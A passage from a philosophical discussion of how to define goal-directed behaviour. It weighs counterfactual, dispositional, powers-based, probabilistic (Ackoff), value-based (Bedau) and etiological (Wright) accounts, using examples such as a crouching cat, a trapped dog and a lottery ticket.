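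Kodaj sees the problem of multiple goals differently, as one about outcomes that always accompany the goal. If the rat always defecates after eating, then whatever leads it to food from many starting points also leads it to defecate, so defecating seems to count as a goal too. Kodaj replies that we could arrange for the rat to eat without defecating. He sets aside as background conditions things that accompany any activity, such as the rat's heartbeat, and argues that every theory of causes and dispositions has to do the same.

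Separating two outcomes shows that they are different, but to tell which one is the goal, we also have to see what the agent does about the one it has lost. A woman who walks to the baker, for example, gets bread and wears down her shoes. If a neighbour offers her a lift there, she accepts, and she doesn't scuff her feet on the pavement afterwards to make up for the missed wear. If the baker is shut, she goes to another one. She is persistent about getting bread but not about wearing down her shoes, so a definition that requires persistence has a good way to exclude this kind of side effect.

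But persistence does not rule out cream as the cat's goal. If a chair stood between the cat and the bowl of cream, the cat would go round it, just as it would follow a mouse round a chair. The woman would not try to wear down her shoes in any circumstances, whereas the cat would pursue cream in some circumstances, although it is not doing so now.

*Teleology* argues that for these theorists the problem is "not merely epistemic". Scheffler's remark about past observation makes it sound like a problem only about evidence, which a better-informed observer could solve, and it would be one if a cat's goal were something over and above its behaviour. The variancy shows why it is not. Suppose an observer knows every possible set of field conditions and the chain that each would determine. This observer has a complete table for the cat, like the one for the rat, and has nothing left to find out about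 how the cat would behave from its present state. Both the mouse and the cream still pass. If having a goal consists only in passing, then the cat has both goals, and there is no further fact about which of them it is crouching for. Anyone who thinks there is such a fact has to reject the definition or add to it. The problem with the dog isn't about evidence either, since we know exactly what the dog did and that the door stayed shut.

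Tugby thinks that counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened in other circumstances, probably offer the best hope for a reductive theory, and Woodfield suggested a version that sets aside any obstacles. Kodaj instead defines goals by dispositions, so that something has the goal of reaching G if it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach G. A disposition can exist without showing itself, as when a fragile glass never breaks, so the dog in the cave can keep its goal. But this definition assigns goals to an animal, not to its particular actions. A cat that likes cream may have a disposition to get cream that lasts all day, including while it crouches at the mousehole, even if it isn't crouching there to get cream.

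## What the agent would do in other circumstances

The dog in the cave never gets out, but it would have left if somebody had opened the door. This suggests loosening Braithwaite's definition, which requires the act to reach its goal. We could instead define the goal as the outcome the agent would have reached if conditions had been suitable, even if that outcome never occurs.

Tugby begins with a simple version for the cat at the mousehole. The cat is crouching in order to catch a mouse if and only if it would catch one, by persistent means, if one came out of the hole. "By persistent means" requires the cat to chase a mouse that runs, so a mouse that blundered into its jaws would not count. To judge whether the statement is true, we imagine a situation that differs from the actual one only as much as it must, with the same cat in the same kitchen, plus a mouse. On the standard account,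 set out in Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, the cat must catch the mouse in all the closest such situations. This version does not mention goals or require a real mouse to exist.

Woodfield formulated a more general version in 1976, while considering how someone like Braithwaite could deal with failure. On this version, as Tugby reports it, the behaviour would have ended in the outcome Γ if the obstacles had been absent, or if an essential condition had not been missing. (Woodfield counted a missing condition as an obstacle too.) The first clause covers the dog, which is blocked by the shut door. The second covers the cat, which lacks a mouse, and the prospector, who lacks gold.

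But we can supply Scheffler's bowl of cream just as easily. Woodfield's clauses remove the obstacles to any outcome we name, so by themselves they don't identify the right one.

### Real goals that the counterfactual misses

The philosopher Lowell Nissen objected that what an agent would do may not match the goal it has. *Teleology* illustrates his objection with the dog, which is pawing at the door to get out of the cave. It is freezing outside, and if the door opened, the dog would feel the cold on its nose and decide to stay in.

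Nissen's own examples, from 1981, concern people. One person has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up once they saw how intimidating the lock looked. Another means to lift a heavy weight but would immediately pull a muscle. Tugby adds a cat whose owner would offer it salmon just as the mouse appeared. The cat prefers salmon, so it would lose interest in the mouse.

In most of these cases, the circumstances we imagine to test for the goal would also change the goal. The weightlifter is a little different, since he might still want to lift the weight after his injury but would no longer be able to. In both kinds of case, the counterfactual is false even though the person or animal has the goal now.

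Adding "and if the dog's goal did not change" gives the right answer, but the definition then uses the word "goal", so it is no longer reductive.

### A counterfactual that fits the wrong goal

The opposite error is also possible. The philosopher Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that systematically misses, so it usually wounds its prey without killing it. It is true that if prey appeared, this bird would pursue it persistently and wound it, but false that it would kill it, even though the bird is trying to kill.

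A defender could ask what the bird would do if the wounded animal lay within reach. Presumably it would strike again if it was trying to kill, and fly off if it wanted only to wound. This is a good reply, and it shows that considering only one counterfactual may mislead us when considering several would not. However, the defender must still explain why the bird's response to a wounded animal reveals its goal better than its response to a healthy one. The natural explanation is that the second strike would be a further attempt to kill, but this already assumes that the bird's goal is to kill.

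### The same trouble with fragile glasses and live wires

Philosophers have also met these difficulties when trying to define dispositions such as fragility and solubility by counterfactuals. On the simplest definition, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Tugby argues that the counterexamples to this definition closely match those to counterfactual definitions of goals.

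A fink removes a disposition as soon as anyone tests for it. C. B. Martin's example is a machine attached to a live wire. We would expect current to flow if a conductor touched the wire, but the machine cuts the power at the moment of contact. The wire is live until then, so it has the disposition even though current would not flow if a conductor touched it. Similarly, the salmon removes the cat's goal as soon as the goal is tested.

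In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), the philosopher David Lewis considered the doubt that if the power lasted even an instant after contact, some current would still flow. He replied that many dispositions need time to take effect. Electrocution, for example, requires a certain power for a certain period, and an ordinary circuit breaker could interrupt it partway. Hunts take time too, so the salmon could arrive after the chase had begun.

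Lewis also proposed a repair. When someone strikes a fragile glass and it breaks, the blow and some property of the glass jointly cause the breaking. Lewis called that property the causal basis of the fragility. A fink works by removing the causal basis, so he required the thing to keep it until the process is over. In outline, his definition is as follows:

*x* is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* now has some intrinsic property *B* such that, if *s* happened to *x* and *x* kept *B* for long enough, *s* and *B* would together cause *r*.

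An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. Lewis also required *B* to include everything that *x* contributes to the cause. Otherwise an object could pass by acquiring the rest of the causal basis during the test.

Tugby adapts the repair by requiring the cat to keep certain psychological and physical properties until the hunt is over. If these include whatever makes it want the mouse, the salmon should no longer matter. But they cannot include all of the cat's properties. Lewis pointed out that a glass whose intrinsic character stayed entirely the same when struck could not bend or vibrate, and so would not break. Likewise, a cat that stayed entirely the same would go on crouching while the mouse walked past.

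We therefore have to choose which properties the cat keeps. If we choose its goal of catching a mouse, the definition is circular. Lewis avoids this by requiring only that there be some suitable property, without naming it. But the cat also likes cream. It would keep this liking if a bowl appeared, and the liking would help cause it to get the cream. Lewis's repair therefore handles the salmon case but still implies that the cat has two goals.

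Another problem is that a thing may keep its causal basis and still not respond because something outside it, which philosophers call an antidote or a mask, interferes. Tugby takes an example from the philosopher Alexander Bird. A pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to undergo a devastating chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent it by absorbing the radiation. The uranium is still disposed to react, and its intrinsic properties are the same, so Lewis's repair does not help. Tugby suggests a similar version of Ehring's example, in which the prey cast strange shadows that disorientate the bird whenever it attacks, so it can miss without anything about it having changed.

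Finally, a mimicker produces the expected effect in something that lacks the disposition. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive noise when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the noise, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it isn't fragile. Lewis thought that something is fragile only if it would break by a certain direct and standard process, which would exclude the dish. We could also require a particular process for goals, but this would not help with the bird that only wounds, since it swoops and strikes just as it would if it were trying to kill.

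### "Unless something prevents it"

Woodfield's clauses about obstacles were meant to exclude unusual interference, which all these examples may seem to involve. But it is difficult to say what counts as an obstacle. Tugby points out that we cannot list every possible obstacle, because there may be indefinitely many. If we instead define an obstacle as anything that would prevent the outcome, the analysis becomes trivial, because it amounts to saying that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it.

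Any agent would bring about any outcome unless something prevented it. The dog would leave the cave unless something prevented it, and so would a stone, since having no legs counts as something that prevents it. Under this definition, every agent would therefore have every goal, and stones would have goals too.

Replacing "no obstacles" with "ideal conditions" does not solve the problem. *Teleology* argues that we would already need some idea of the dog's goal to decide which conditions were ideal. Mild weather is ideal if the dog wants to go out, but a shut door might be better if it wants to keep other animals away from its food.

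We could also appeal to normal conditions, since salmon does not normally arrive at the same moment as a mouse. *Teleological Dispositions* (Kroll 2017) finds two faults with this move as applied to dispositions. First, interference is often normal, as when street noise keeps a tired person awake. Second, if someone survives a poison by taking an antidote, we may say that the poison would normally have killed him, but if asked why, we are likely to answer that it is disposed to kill. Our idea of what is normal then depends on the disposition we were trying to define. The same seems true of goals. Cats often miss mice, so a failed hunt is not rare, and we can call it abnormal only if we already assume that the cat was trying to catch the mouse.

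### A suitable proportion of cases

Perhaps the mistake is to rely on what would happen in one kind of situation. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that conditional definitions face five problems besides finks and masks. One is the Achilles' heel. Vetter describes their example of a very sturdy concrete block that withstands great force but would break if it fell on one particular corner at exactly the right angle. The block isn't fragile, even though it would break in that one situation. Conversely, some fragile glasses happen to survive one particular kind of fall.

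Manley and Wasserman therefore propose that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a condition *C* if and only if it would do so in a suitable proportion of *C*-cases, the specific ways in which *C* could come about. The block breaks in too few of the cases in which it falls to count as fragile. The proposal also allows one thing to be more fragile than another, because it would break in more cases.

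Tugby regards this as one of the more promising proposals about dispositions, and it is easy to adapt to goals. Imagine a hundred ways in which a mouse could come out of the hole. The cat catches the mouse in sixty, the mouse gets away in thirty-seven, and the owner arrives with salmon in three. If sixty is enough, catching a mouse can be the cat's goal. We no longer need to say which cases involve obstacles, because we count them with the rest. Likewise, the frost at the cave door would not matter if the dog would leave in most other weather.

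How fully we describe each case matters. Vetter considers an object that has a 99 per cent chance of breaking however it falls. If "would break" means breaking in all of the closest possible situations, then there is no way of falling in which this object would break, although it is surely fragile. She therefore treats each case as a complete possible history, centred on the object at a certain time. The object either breaks or survives in each history, and we count the histories. Hunts would need the same treatment, because a cat may have a good chance of catching a mouse that comes out in a given way without being certain to catch it.

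Vetter also objects that it is unclear what the proportion is supposed to be suitable for, and this objection is harder to answer. A fragile thing might break in 70 per cent of the cases in which someone drops it. Manley and Wasserman imagine a man who is disposed to become violent in the evening and would do so on about a third of evenings. If we count every situation, including those in which a glass stands safely in a cupboard, even a fragile glass might break in less than 1 per cent of cases. A "suitable proportion" can therefore be almost anything between none and all. If it just means whichever proportion makes the statement about the disposition true, we learn very little from it.

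The proposal also does not solve the multiple-goals problem. Since cream is easier to get than mice, any threshold low enough to count the mouse as a goal also counts the cream. Ehring's bird is a harder case, because it wounds its prey in nearly every case and kills in hardly any. A low threshold would count both wounding and killing as its goals, while a high one would count only wounding, which is the wrong goal. For the geometers who tried to square the circle, the proportion of successes is zero, so no threshold above zero would count squaring the circle as their goal. Counting cases in this way does not seem to be enough to identify an act's goal, though whether its chance of success can do so is a wider question.

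### Powers directed at outcomes that may never occur

*Teleology* asks what makes these counterfactuals true. The natural answer is that the dog would leave if the door opened because it wants to get out. But then its goal explains the counterfactual, whereas a reductive definition has to explain the goal in terms of the counterfactual.

Tugby proposes that we accept the natural answer. He starts with powers, which Friend and Kimpton-Nye distinguish from dispositions in *Dispositions and Powers*. Few philosophers would deny that glasses are disposed to break, but only some posit powers, which are properties meant to explain why things behave as they do. On Tugby's view, powers are real properties that we cannot define by counterfactuals, and each power is by its nature directed at some outcome, called its manifestation. A complex system is goal-directed, he thinks, when it has a power that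 is plastic and persistent. An electron's power to repel other electrons is directed at an end, but the electron is too simple to have a goal.

He develops this using Kroll's account. For Kroll, being disposed to break under a blow is being in a state directed at the end of breaking under a blow. When something activates such a state, either the end comes about at once or a process directed at it begins, which would reach the end if it were not interrupted. The dog's pawing could be such a process, which the shut door interrupts. Kroll can mention interruptions without making his account trivial because he is describing what follows from a directed state, not defining one.

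As with Kodaj's dispositions, failure is easy to understand, because the dog can have a power directed at leaving the cave even if it never leaves. Finks and antidotes are no longer counterexamples, since they remove or block a power that was really there. The theory also allows latent goals. A missile in its storage bay is not seeking a target, but *Teleology* counts it as having a latent power to do so.

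If directedness is a relation, it may still be unclear what a state is related to when the outcome it is directed at never happens. Tugby answers by distinguishing a type of outcome from its particular occurrences. The solubility of a cube of salt is related to dissolving in general, even if the cube stays dry forever and never actually dissolves. Tugby holds that such types exist even if nothing ever instantiates them. This is a version of Platonism, the view that there are abstract things that do not depend on concrete examples. A prospector's power could similarly be directed at finding gold as a type of outcome, even if he never finds any.

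Impossible goals are harder for the powers theory to explain. Ehring imagined someone trying to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Tugby thinks there could be a type for this outcome even though the laws of nature forbid it, so the person's behaviour could still be directed at it. He doubts that there are types for logically impossible outcomes, and he leaves open whether anyone can have such a goal. Past attempts to square the circle suggest that people can. Tugby allows that such cases might need a separate kind of goal-directedness, without a corresponding power, in which case the powers theory would not be a complete account of goals.

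The theory also gives up on reduction, since it explains having a goal as being directed at an end and then treats that directedness as a basic fact about the world. This is more than a change of words, because it implies that goals explain counterfactuals and that a thing can have a goal regardless of what anyone designed it for. But the theory does not explain what it is for an act to be directed at an outcome. *Teleology* reports that Manley and Wasserman made a similar complaint about Kroll, that his basic notion of directedness is no clearer than the notion of a disposition. The theory also leaves open how plastic and persistent a power must be to count as a goal. Tugby prefers a low threshold, which makes it harder to exclude simple physical systems.

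Tugby holds that a system's goal is whatever outcome its characteristic plastic and persistent powers are directed at. This works well for a thermostat, which has one such power, but a cat has many, so the objection to Kodaj's dispositions applies here too. Tugby separates immediate powers from remote ones. A kind doctor is physically able to murder but would have to change radically before she could do it, so she has no immediate power to murder. This distinction does not answer the objection, because the cat would not have to change much to go after cream.

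The distinction between latent and active powers is more useful here. While the cat crouches at the mousehole, its power to get cream could be latent and its power to catch mice active, so only the second would give its present goal. This seems right, but we need to know what makes a power active in a particular act. The woman on her way to the baker is able to buy bread and to buy stamps, and either power could produce the same walk. Her power to buy bread is active if her walk is an exercise of it, and our only reason to say so is that she went out for bread.

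## Counting any outcome the act tends to produce

Nobody can win a lottery without a ticket, so buying one is causally relevant to winning even if the ticket loses, as it nearly always does. This relevance doesn't depend on a signal from the prize. Perhaps an act can be related to its goal as weakly as this, and the goal is an outcome that the act tends to produce, makes more likely or is needed for.

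Scientists already explain many things in roughly this way. *Teleology* describes functional explanations that refer to a possible future outcome something tends to bring about. It also quotes an example from the philosopher Edward Feser that shows the risk of counting side effects as purposes. Bear DNA makes bears large and furry, and so makes them good mascots for football teams, but only the size and the fur seem to be what the DNA is for.

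### Producers and products

The American philosopher Edgar A. Singer, Jr. distinguished producing something from causing it in the strict sense. C. West Churchman and his student Russell Ackoff applied the distinction to organisations. According to INFORMS's *Brief Biography* of Ackoff, both men followed Singer's "experimentalism", a doctrine about proper scientific procedure.

Ackoff (1993) explained the strict sense of "cause" in a lecture, *From Mechanistic to Systemic Thinking*. He struck a switch with a coin and a light came on. In this sense, the blow caused the light only if it was both necessary (no light without it) and sufficient (it guaranteed the light). Ackoff complained that this way of thinking leaves out the environment. For example, the law of freely falling bodies describes a fall in a vacuum, and scientists build laboratories to keep outside influences away.

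Ackoff's *Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (1971) defined a looser relation, in which one thing produces another if, in a given environment and over a given period, the first is necessary but not sufficient for the second. For example, an acorn may be necessary for an oak to grow in a certain field, but the oak also needs soil and water. Ackoff called these further requirements coproducers, and he called a producer a "probabilistic cause". In another of his examples, a person turns on a light when it gets dark. The darkness produces this response but does not guarantee it, since the person could have sat in the dark.

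A producer does not guarantee its product, so the same event can lead to different behaviour on different occasions. Ackoff used this to define goal-seeking. A goal-seeking system can respond to the same event in different ways until it produces a particular state, and producing that state is its goal. His example is an electronic rat in a maze, which turns right when it meets a wall. If a wall stops it again, it tries the opposite direction, and if that fails, it goes back the way it came. Ackoff noted that such systems may fail to reach their goals in some situations.

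Ackoff and Emery (1972), in *On Purposeful Systems*, started from the concepts of traditional mechanism and derived function, choice, goal-seeking and purposefulness from them in turn. Their account needs a measure of how well an act serves an outcome, which they called its efficiency. Ackoff (1962), in *A definitial note on cooperation, conflict, and competition*, had already defined this as the probability of the outcome *O*, given that an individual *I* chooses the course of action *C* in the environment *N*:

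*E* = P(*O* | *C*, *I*, *N*)

Suppose a woman wants bread before the baker shuts. She might walk, with a 0.7 chance of getting it, or take the bus, with a 0.9 chance. These probabilities are the efficiencies of the two actions for getting bread. The woman is in what Ackoff called a "purposeful state" because she meets his three conditions. First, the individual must have some probability of choosing each of at least two courses of action. Second, at least one outcome must have value for the individual. Third, for some valued outcome, two of the available actions must have unequal efficiencies, both above zero, so that the choice makes a difference.

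### When the product never occurs

Ackoff's definition of producing, taken literally, does not require the product to occur, although we would not ordinarily say that an acorn had produced an oak if the acorn rotted. The acorn can be necessary for an oak to grow in the field even if no oak ever does. Efficiency allows for failure more clearly, because an act's efficiency does not depend on what happens afterwards. Walking has a 0.7 chance of getting the woman her bread even on a day when the baker sells out before she arrives.

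However, the requirement that efficiencies be above zero excludes a prospector searching for gold in a hill that has none. Every way of digging there has an efficiency of zero for finding gold, so he is not in a purposeful state with respect to gold. His search does not fit the terms Ackoff defined in 1971 either. Ackoff defined a purposeful system's goal as a preferred outcome that it can obtain within a specified period. An "objective" takes longer than that period, and an "ideal" can never be obtained but can be approached without limit, such as observations free of all error. The prospector cannot obtain gold from this hill in any period, and digging deeper does not bring him any nearer to it.

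This scheme fits the geometers who tried to square the circle surprisingly well. With a straightedge and compass, one can construct a square whose area is as close as one likes to that of a given circle, so an exact construction might count as an ideal. But many geometers would not have accepted a close approximation as progress. Chemists who search for an element that does not exist, however, cannot approach it at all.

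### Three strengths of the relation

"Tends to produce" can mean several things, and it helps to separate three of them.

On the reading closest to Ackoff's definition of producing, the act is necessary for the outcome, meaning that in the circumstances the outcome would not occur without it. An act can meet this condition and still fail, since buying a losing ticket was as necessary for winning as buying the winning one. But the condition fits badly with the idea that an agent can reach a goal by several routes. If a neighbour would have brought the woman a loaf had she stayed at home, her walk was not necessary for her to get bread, even though she walked in order to get it.

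Probability-raising avoids this difficulty. An act *A* raises the probability of an outcome *O* if the outcome is more likely with the act than without it:

P(*O* | *A*) > P(*O* | not *A*)

If the neighbour is forgetful, the walk still improves the woman's chances. An act that is necessary for an outcome also raises the outcome's probability, as long as the act gives it some chance of happening. The act can still fail if that chance is less than 100%.

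The strongest of the three is usual production, which requires the act to raise the outcome's probability above some threshold, such as one half. A high probability alone would not be enough, because the sun will very probably rise tomorrow whatever anyone does today. This condition allows for occasional failure but excludes outcomes the act is unlikely to produce.

None of the three versions handles impossible goals. Nothing the geometers did could raise the probability of squaring the circle above zero. The necessary-condition version has the opposite problem, because it counts every act as a necessary condition of squaring the circle. The circle can't be squared at all, so it can't be squared without sneezing, which trivially makes a sneeze a necessary condition. We could require the outcome to be possible, as Ackoff in effect did, but that excludes the geometers again.

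Absent goal-objects raise a related problem, since an act's chance of success depends on how fully we describe the environment. If one in fifty hills in a district contains gold, digging in "a hill in this district" has some chance of success, but digging in a particular hill that has no gold has none. The same problem arises in ordinary gambling. The printer settles whether a scratchcard wins before anybody buys it, so the buyer of a losing card had no chance, given all the facts. Somebody who buys a ticket for next week's draw may have a real chance. But both buy in order to win, and it would be strange if only one of them could have that goal.

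We could use the chance the buyer believes she has. The definition would then include the scratchcard, the barren hill and even the circle, but it would depend on the agent's beliefs as well as on what the act tends to produce.

### One lottery ticket

Suppose a woman goes into a shop with £2 and buys a ticket for next week's draw, hoping to win the only prize. If she had not bought the ticket, there is a 0.2 chance that she would have spent the £2 on chocolate and got a printed receipt. Otherwise she would have kept the money. All the numbers in this example are invented.

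| Outcome | Probability if she buys the ticket | Probability if she does not | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wins the prize | 0.0000001 | 0 | +0.0000001 |
| She holds a losing ticket | 0.9999999 | 0 | +0.9999999 |
| She is poorer after the draw | 0.9999999 | 0.2 | +0.7999999 |
| She leaves the shop with a slip of paper | 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| She eats chocolate from the shop | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| It rains on the day of the draw | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

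Probability-raising correctly includes winning. It excludes the chocolate, which the purchase makes less likely, and the rain, which the purchase does not affect. It also improves on the definitions that could not distinguish the mouse from the cream, because it compares crouching at the mousehole with not crouching there. This comparison excludes the cream, though not the bird.

If every outcome that an act makes more likely counts as a goal, then the goals of buying a lottery ticket include being poorer, owning a slip of paper and holding a losing ticket. This criterion counts nearly every side effect as a goal, since acts usually raise the probability of what they produce.

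A threshold of one half is worse, because it keeps all three side effects and drops the prize, the only outcome in the table that she wanted when she bought the ticket. We would have to lower the threshold to one in ten million to include the prize, and all the side effects would still pass.

We also can't identify the goal by ranking the outcomes and taking the highest. Ranking by probability puts the slip of paper first. Ranking by the change in probability puts the losing ticket first, and the prize last among the outcomes that the purchase makes more likely. Ranking by how many times more likely the purchase makes each outcome doesn't single out the prize either. The purchase makes the slip of paper five times more likely, but it takes both winning and holding a losing ticket from impossible to possible, so those two tie for first with an infinite ratio.

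This problem is clearest in the necessary-condition version. Buying a ticket is necessary but not sufficient for both winning and losing, so by Ackoff's definition the purchase is related to both outcomes in the same way. The "not sufficient" condition excludes owning a ticket, which the purchase guarantees, but it would also exclude any goal that an agent is certain to reach.

The management consultant Stafford Beer's slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does has similar consequences. Beer thought it pointless to call something a system's purpose if the system constantly fails to do it, which amounts to setting a threshold. The blog Astral Codex Ten objected in 2025 that the slogan would make a cancer hospital's purpose curing two-thirds of its patients, when the hospital is trying to cure as many as it can. The slogan would also make emitting four billion pounds of carbon dioxide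 the purpose of New York's buses. These examples concern institutions, but they involve the same two errors as the lottery ticket example, mistaking the usual degree of success for the aim and a reliable side effect for a purpose.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* discusses a weaker reading that many commenters preferred, which is that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it has a hidden purpose that it is achieving. This is sensible advice about evidence, and the blog accepted it as such, but it does not define what a purpose is. Repeated failure is also weak evidence of a hidden purpose when everyone knew that success was unlikely. For example, a woman who has bought a losing lottery ticket every week for thirty years probably still wants to win.

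### Degrees of directedness

Accepting all these outcomes as goals to different degrees would not help, because we would still need to know what the degree measures. If it measures the probability of the outcome, or how much the act raises that probability, then buying the ticket is directed very strongly at owning a slip of paper and hardly at all at winning. Degrees do help with borderline cases, such as whether a very simple mechanism has a goal at all.

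Efficiency also seems to be the wrong thing to measure. A surgeon may perform one operation that succeeds 95 times in 100 and another that succeeds 5 times in 100. She is trying to save the patient just as much in the second operation as in the first, although she is less likely to succeed.

### Other acts that would serve the same outcome

A more promising addition is to consider what else the agent would do instead. If the shop had no tickets left, the woman would go to another shop or buy one online. An online ticket does not come on a slip of paper, so getting the paper is not common to all the acts she would substitute. Both purchases would leave her poorer, but she would also accept a free ticket. Ackoff's goal-seeking systems have a similar range of alternative acts, since the electronic rat tries different turns until it gets out.

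This excludes many side effects, but it doesn't always exclude enough. Everything the rat tries drains its battery, so a flat battery, like escape from the maze, is a common result of its efforts. Every substitute the woman would accept gives her an entry in a draw. The entry is a means to the prize and is far more likely than the prize, so looking for what the substitutes have in common favours the means over the end.

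Perhaps we should also consider when the agent stops. The rat stops when it gets out, however much charge is left in its battery. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, include stopping among three requirements for genuinely teleological behaviour. Something must start the action in relation to a goal, the agent must adjust the action or change strategy along the way, and the action must end in a meaningful way, for example because the agent recognises success or coherently gives up.

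These requirements describe a hunt or an escape well, but they already mention a goal, so we cannot use them to say in other terms what the goal is. If we remove the word and take the goal to be whatever has happened when the agent stops, we get the wrong answer for the lottery, because the woman stops buying once she has a ticket, days before the draw. She also has nothing to adjust after that, since she cannot influence which numbers come up.

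### Adding what the agent values

Ackoff had a better answer to the slip of paper, since his second condition requires an outcome that the individual values. He explained value in terms of behaviour, as the probability that a purposeful system would produce an outcome if it could obtain any one of a set of alternatives with certainty. If the woman could choose between the prize, a slip of paper and the loss of £2, she would take the prize. The prize therefore has the highest relative value, and buying the ticket makes her more likely to get it.

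This gives the right answer for the lottery, which strongly favours Ackoff's full account over the bare relation. But choosing the most valued outcome that the act makes more likely fails in other cases. Suppose the woman walks to the shop for milk, and anyone who walks there has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a £50 note on the pavement. Offered either the milk or £50, she would take the £50. Walking also makes finding the note more likely than staying at home does, and the chance is a thousand times better than that of winning the lottery. The rule would therefore make the note her goal, even though she went out for milk.

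We can repair this by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability, as Ackoff did to calculate the expected value of a purposeful state. The note is then worth half a penny to her, much less than the carton of milk she will almost certainly get. The prize still comes first for the lottery ticket, because nothing else in the table that the ticket makes more likely is worth anything to her.

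The remaining difficulty is the welcome side effect. Walking to the shop is good exercise. The woman knows this and would choose the health benefit over a carton of milk. But today she wasn't thinking about her health and went out because there was no milk for the tea. A perfectly consistent agent might give every benefit its proper weight on every occasion, so that all of them were among her reasons. People often don't, so calculating what an act is worth to someone may not identify her goal in doing it.

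The account also has trouble with impossible outcomes. We cannot observe, or even coherently imagine, what a geometer would do if he could obtain a squared circle with certainty.

It is also unclear which things can have values in this sense. Ackoff defined a purposeful system as one that can produce the same outcome in different ways, and different outcomes, without any change in its state. A roulette wheel seems to do this, if we describe its state no more finely than a gambler could. It can stop on red at many numbers, and it can stop on black. The probability that it stops on red would then look like the relative value of red to the wheel. Ackoff would surely have replied, rightly, that the wheel does not choose. But choosing must then involve more than producing different outcomes with certain probabilities, and the account needs to explain what else it involves.

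### Bedau's condition that the outcome be good

Bedau rejected the attempts to exclude pendulums and marbles by their physical organisation and proposed a different kind of value condition. He argued that a marble in a bowl has no goal because returning to the bottom has no value for anything. To test this, he imagined a creature whose organ of balance is something like a marble in a bowl. The marble moves as before, but its movements are now good for the creature, so the organ has a function and is part of a goal-directed system. The same is true if people use a marble in a bowl to measure how stable a surface is.

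Bedau denied that the marble acquires its function simply by belonging to something more complicated. He argued that a solar system with many planets, moons and comets could contain a simple system that returns to equilibrium, and neither would need to have a goal. He concluded that the difference between having a goal and merely behaving as if one had a goal is qualitative, so adding more variables or causal connections cannot produce it.

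The condition relies on things being good *for* something, which for Bedau meant roughly that the beneficiary has interests of its own, that the beneficiary's good does not depend on how much anyone else values it, and that the thing promotes those interests or is part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense. The vortex in a draining bath also needs a continual supply of water to last, but water is not good for it because it has no interests.

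Goodness can also apply to outcomes that never occur, since winning would be good for the woman even if she loses. Requiring that the act make a good outcome more likely would therefore allow for failure and exclude the slip of paper. It would also exclude being £2 poorer, if we count only what is good for her. But Bedau's condition allows the benefit to go to anyone or anything, and her £2 is good for whoever owns the lottery. If we count only benefits to the agent, we exclude people who act for others, such as a father who buys a ticket so that his daughter can have the prize. We could count benefits to whomever the agent is acting for, but then the definition would again depend on the agent's purpose.

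People also pursue things that are bad for them. Winning might ruin the woman's life, but she would still have bought the ticket in order to win. If we say instead that the outcome must seem good to her, we are describing how she sees the outcome rather than her interests. Walking to the shop is as much of a problem here as it was for Ackoff, because the exercise really is good for her.

Bedau introduced value to explain what pendulums lack, not to choose among the outcomes of a single act, and it does the first much better. But value may not belong in a reductive analysis, because the account is circular if something's good is whatever fulfils its natural purpose. Bedau answered that we can explain goodness in other ways, and that even a circular account could be informative if it showed how two families of concepts fit together. He also argued that whether a plant is flourishing is a fact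 we can investigate like any other. These replies are reasonable, but the last works better for plants than for the lottery case, because what would be good for the woman probably depends in part on what she is trying to do with her life.

### Tendency as a necessary condition only

On its own, probability-raising excludes outcomes that an act makes less likely or does not affect. It does not separate the goal from side effects and means, or exclude things without goals. A stone falling towards a window makes broken glass more likely, and a river makes silt more likely to reach the sea.

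A defender can reply that nobody meant the relation to identify goals by itself. Ackoff listed efficiency as one condition of a purposeful state, alongside choice and value, so he never claimed that raising an outcome's probability was enough to make it a goal. On this defence, the relation is not too permissive, because it only narrows down the possible goals and something else has to pick out the actual one.

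This is a good reply to the charge of permissiveness, but even as a necessary condition, the relation is too strict. A gambler who blows on the dice for luck is trying to throw a six, which is possible, but blowing does not change the chance. Some acts even make their goals less likely. Someone may try so hard to fall asleep before an important day that the effort keeps her awake. Ackoff's own condition is more lenient here than probability-raising, because it requires the available acts to differ in efficiency but does not require the agent to choose the more efficient one. It can therefore include the sleepless person if reading a dull book would give her a better chance of falling asleep, but it still excludes the gambler if his only choice is whether to blow on the dice.

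A defender of this view could say that an act's goal is what acts of that kind tend to produce, so trying to sleep is aimed at sleep even if it fails tonight, because it usually works. But blowing on dice never works, so the gambler's act belongs to no kind that would help the defender, unless we describe it as "doing something he thinks will bring a six". That description fits, but it relies on his belief to identify his goal.

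Even when an act helps bring about an outcome, we still need a way to tell whether that outcome is its goal. The philosopher Larry Wright added that the act must occur *because* it tends to bring the outcome about. Buying a ticket tends to leave a person with a slip of paper, but that is not why the woman bought hers.

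## Requiring that the tendency explain the act

Wright's definition keeps the loose relation between act and outcome and adds a condition to it. An agent S does B for the sake of G if and only if:

(i) B tends to bring about G, and

(ii) B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Koons, in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, calls this higher-order causation because the causal link between act and outcome is itself one of the act's causes.

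Nearly every side effect meets the first clause, but the second excludes most of them. A woman's walk to the baker tends to wear down her shoes, but she would have gone in shoes that never wore out, so the wear meets only the first clause. Getting bread meets both, because she would not have gone if walking there had no tendency to get her bread. A stone falling towards a window also fails the second clause, since it would take the same path if the glass were unbreakable.

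"Tends" describes a type of act, so the analysis can still apply when a particular act fails. Pawing at doors tends to get dogs out, and the dog in the cave may be pawing for that reason even though this door never opens. The second clause can also show that the cat's goal is the mouse rather than the bird. Crouching is a good way to catch either, but if this cat crouches at holes because doing so catches mice, the bird does not explain its crouching.

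### "Required", "tends" and "whenever"

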